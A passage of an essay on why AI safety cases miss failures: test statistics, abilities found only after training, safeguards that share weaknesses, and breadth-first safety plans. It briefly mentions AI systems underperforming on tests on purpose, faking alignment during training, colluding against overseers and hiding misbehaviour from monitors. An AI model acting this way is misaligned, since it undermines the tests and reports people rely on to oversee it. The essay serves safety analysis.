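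Someone had to think of the archive reader, the runtime and the impossible assumption about x, just as someone has to think of a low dose. So a proof narrows the search for failures but doesn't solve the completeness problem. A reviewer of HACL\* can spend less time looking for subtle mathematical errors in the verified code and more time checking the 1,800 unverified lines and the specifications.

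### When tests take the place of proof

An inability argument has the same structure as these proofs. Its condition is that the model lacks some ability. If every route to a harm needs that ability, the argument covers even the routes nobody has listed. For example, a model that can't find security flaws can't use them to break into a hospital, a bank or anything else.

The difference is that the developer has tests instead of a proof. Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row, and each attempt is independent. The highest success rate p that fits this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by:

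(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that has failed 300 times in a row might still succeed 1% of the time, so a criminal who could make 10,000 attempts might succeed about 100 times. To show that the rate is below 1 in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion failures in a row. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also warn that testing alone isn't enough when people need very high confidence.

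Even that calculation favors the developer, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. A criminal may have better tools or more patience than the testers, or the model may do badly on the tests on purpose. Some routes may also not require the ability, as outside reviewers found with Google DeepMind's case.

An inability argument can still be good evidence about a weak model. If a model can't complete the simplest step of an attack even with expert help, evaluators don't need a very large number of tests to conclude that it can't carry out the whole attack. The argument gets much harder to make as models approach dangerous levels of capability.

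### Why AI makes the list harder to complete

The company that builds a general-purpose model usually doesn't know where people will use it. As Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise, a hazard depends on the surroundings, so much of the hazard analysis falls to whoever builds a product on top of the model. The hospital knows about the tired pharmacist on its ward but may know little about the model, and the model's developer has never seen the ward. Each could write a careful list and miss a failure that depends on both the model and the ward.

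After training a model, developers also discover abilities they didn't plan for. Anthropic didn't explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to exploit security flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. A hazard list based on what the developers meant to teach the model could have left out hacking.

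The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris makes a more basic objection to borrowing safety cases from aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those fields mostly have to manage complexity. An aircraft has a huge number of parts, but people can understand and test each one. An AI system may have only a few parts, but nobody understands them well. The risks AI companies want to control are also adversarial, since a person or the AI itself may be trying to get around the safeguards.

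An unlisted failure is much more dangerous when someone wants to exploit it. Suppose that, by chance, about 1 order in 10,000 falls into a gap in the ward's checks. Someone who knows about the gap and wants to hurt patients can use it every time. For example, an attacker who knew that the limit was 500 milligrams could order 490 for a child who needs 200, a dose that would otherwise be ordered only by an unlucky accident.

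The usual reply is that developers can adapt the method to cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents, while companies would still have to show that the risk is acceptable. Engineers have tried this in computer security, though Shlegeris considers that work experimental. Others replied that researchers might learn to build AI systems that don't turn against their users, so a safety case wouldn't have to treat the AI as an opponent. Shlegeris accepted that the original argument had overlooked this possibility.

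Both sides seem partly right. A claim that a condition always holds suits an adversarial problem, since a proof about every possible file covers the ones an attacker would choose. But the Claude agent found gaps around the proved compression program in only about 19 hours of fuzzing. A developer who expects an opponent should assume that any gap within reach will eventually be found. Past rates of accidental failure are of little use in predicting what an opponent will find.

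### Safeguards that share the same weaknesses

Most AI developers use more than one safeguard, hoping that if one misses a failure, another will stop it. This could protect people even from failures nobody has listed, but it works much less well if the safeguards tend to fail in the same circumstances.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They ask which of seven general failure modes could defeat each one:

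| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---:|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
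| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

That makes 27 of the 49 combinations. The failure modes, with the number of techniques each affects, are:

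- The model learns something dangerous from its safety training, such as behaving well only in familiar situations (6).
- Its capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly (4).
- It starts pretending early in training to share its developers' aims (4).
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general (4).
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be no easier than doing it (4).
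- Several AI systems work together against their overseers (3).
- Developers won't or can't pay the extra cost of safety (2).

The same six failure modes apply to AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a developer who already uses the first gains no protection against them by adding the second. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because only one failure mode, the danger from safety training, clearly applies to both, though nobody knows yet whether debate works well in the most capable models. When developers add a safeguard, they should therefore ask what it would catch that the existing ones would miss. A fairly unreliable technique may be worth more than a better one that shares the weaknesses of the safeguards already in use.

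The counts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their discussion suggests that deception and collusion could also affect iterated amplification, which would give it four failure modes instead of two. Two techniques that share a failure mode may still fail on different occasions. The comparison leaves out monitoring and testing, which might catch some of what the training techniques miss. Dung and Mai also say that their list of seven failure modes is incomplete.

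### Preparing for what the list leaves out

The best-measured way to address failures that developers have missed is to have independent teams list the risks separately. As the hospital studies showed, a second list adds many risks, and the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many are still missing. But teams that work from the same diagram can all miss what it leaves out, so an AI developer would do better to give its teams different starting points and include people who will use the system.

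Another option is to leave a margin for unknown risk. The hospitals' two antibiotic teams found 83 of an estimated 147 failures. If the ones they missed were just as dangerous on average, the total risk would be about 1.8 times the listed risk (147 ÷ 83). A team in that position should accept the system only if the listed risk is well below the limit. The calculation is crude, because one missed failure could be worse than all the others together. Nobody seems to have estimated how many risk pathways are missing from an AI developer's list.

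Engineers can also build a margin into the design. Civil aviation rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a design that meets this requirement should survive some faults that nobody predicted. The requirement helps only if engineers apply it properly, which they failed to do with the Boeing 737's sensor.

Incident reports can reveal failures that every team missed. Hospitals can use these reports to extend an FMEA, as in the radiotherapy scheme. Bug reports do the same for software. For example, HACL\*'s users found bugs when they tested the library on kinds of computer that its developers' automatic tests didn't cover. But people report only some of what goes wrong, and hospital staff seem to report only a small share. Reporting also comes too late if the first incident is a catastrophe, and any misbehaviour that a model hides would be missing from the reports.

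A safety case can instead list the conditions under which it stops being valid. For example, the ward might stop using the assistant if one pharmacist has to check more than 40 orders an hour, without anyone having to predict which patient would be harmed. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, automates this for its verified software. Whenever someone changes the code, a computer rechecks the proofs before accepting the change. OpenAI's training guidelines include a similar rule for AI, but apparently nobody has published evidence on whether such conditions stop a training run in time. They depend on someone noticing that a condition has been met, and it is much harder to notice that a model has become able to deceive its monitors than to notice that code has changed.

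Michael Dickens wants AI companies to have plans that don't depend on one account of how events will go. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, counts eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan needs, including that AI improves without large unexpected jumps and that tests can bring out any dangerous abilities. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would hold is:

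0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

A broader plan would include actions that work when other parts of the plan fail. Suppose a company has three such actions, each with a 60% chance of being enough on its own. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three depend on the same assumption, that chance could be only 60%.

Dickens offers an argument but no data on whether broader plans work better. Google's plan already has some breadth, since it includes measures both to prevent misalignment and to limit the harm from a misaligned model. Dickens wrote most of the article soon after that plan came out and wasn't sure how well the article described companies' plans in 2026.
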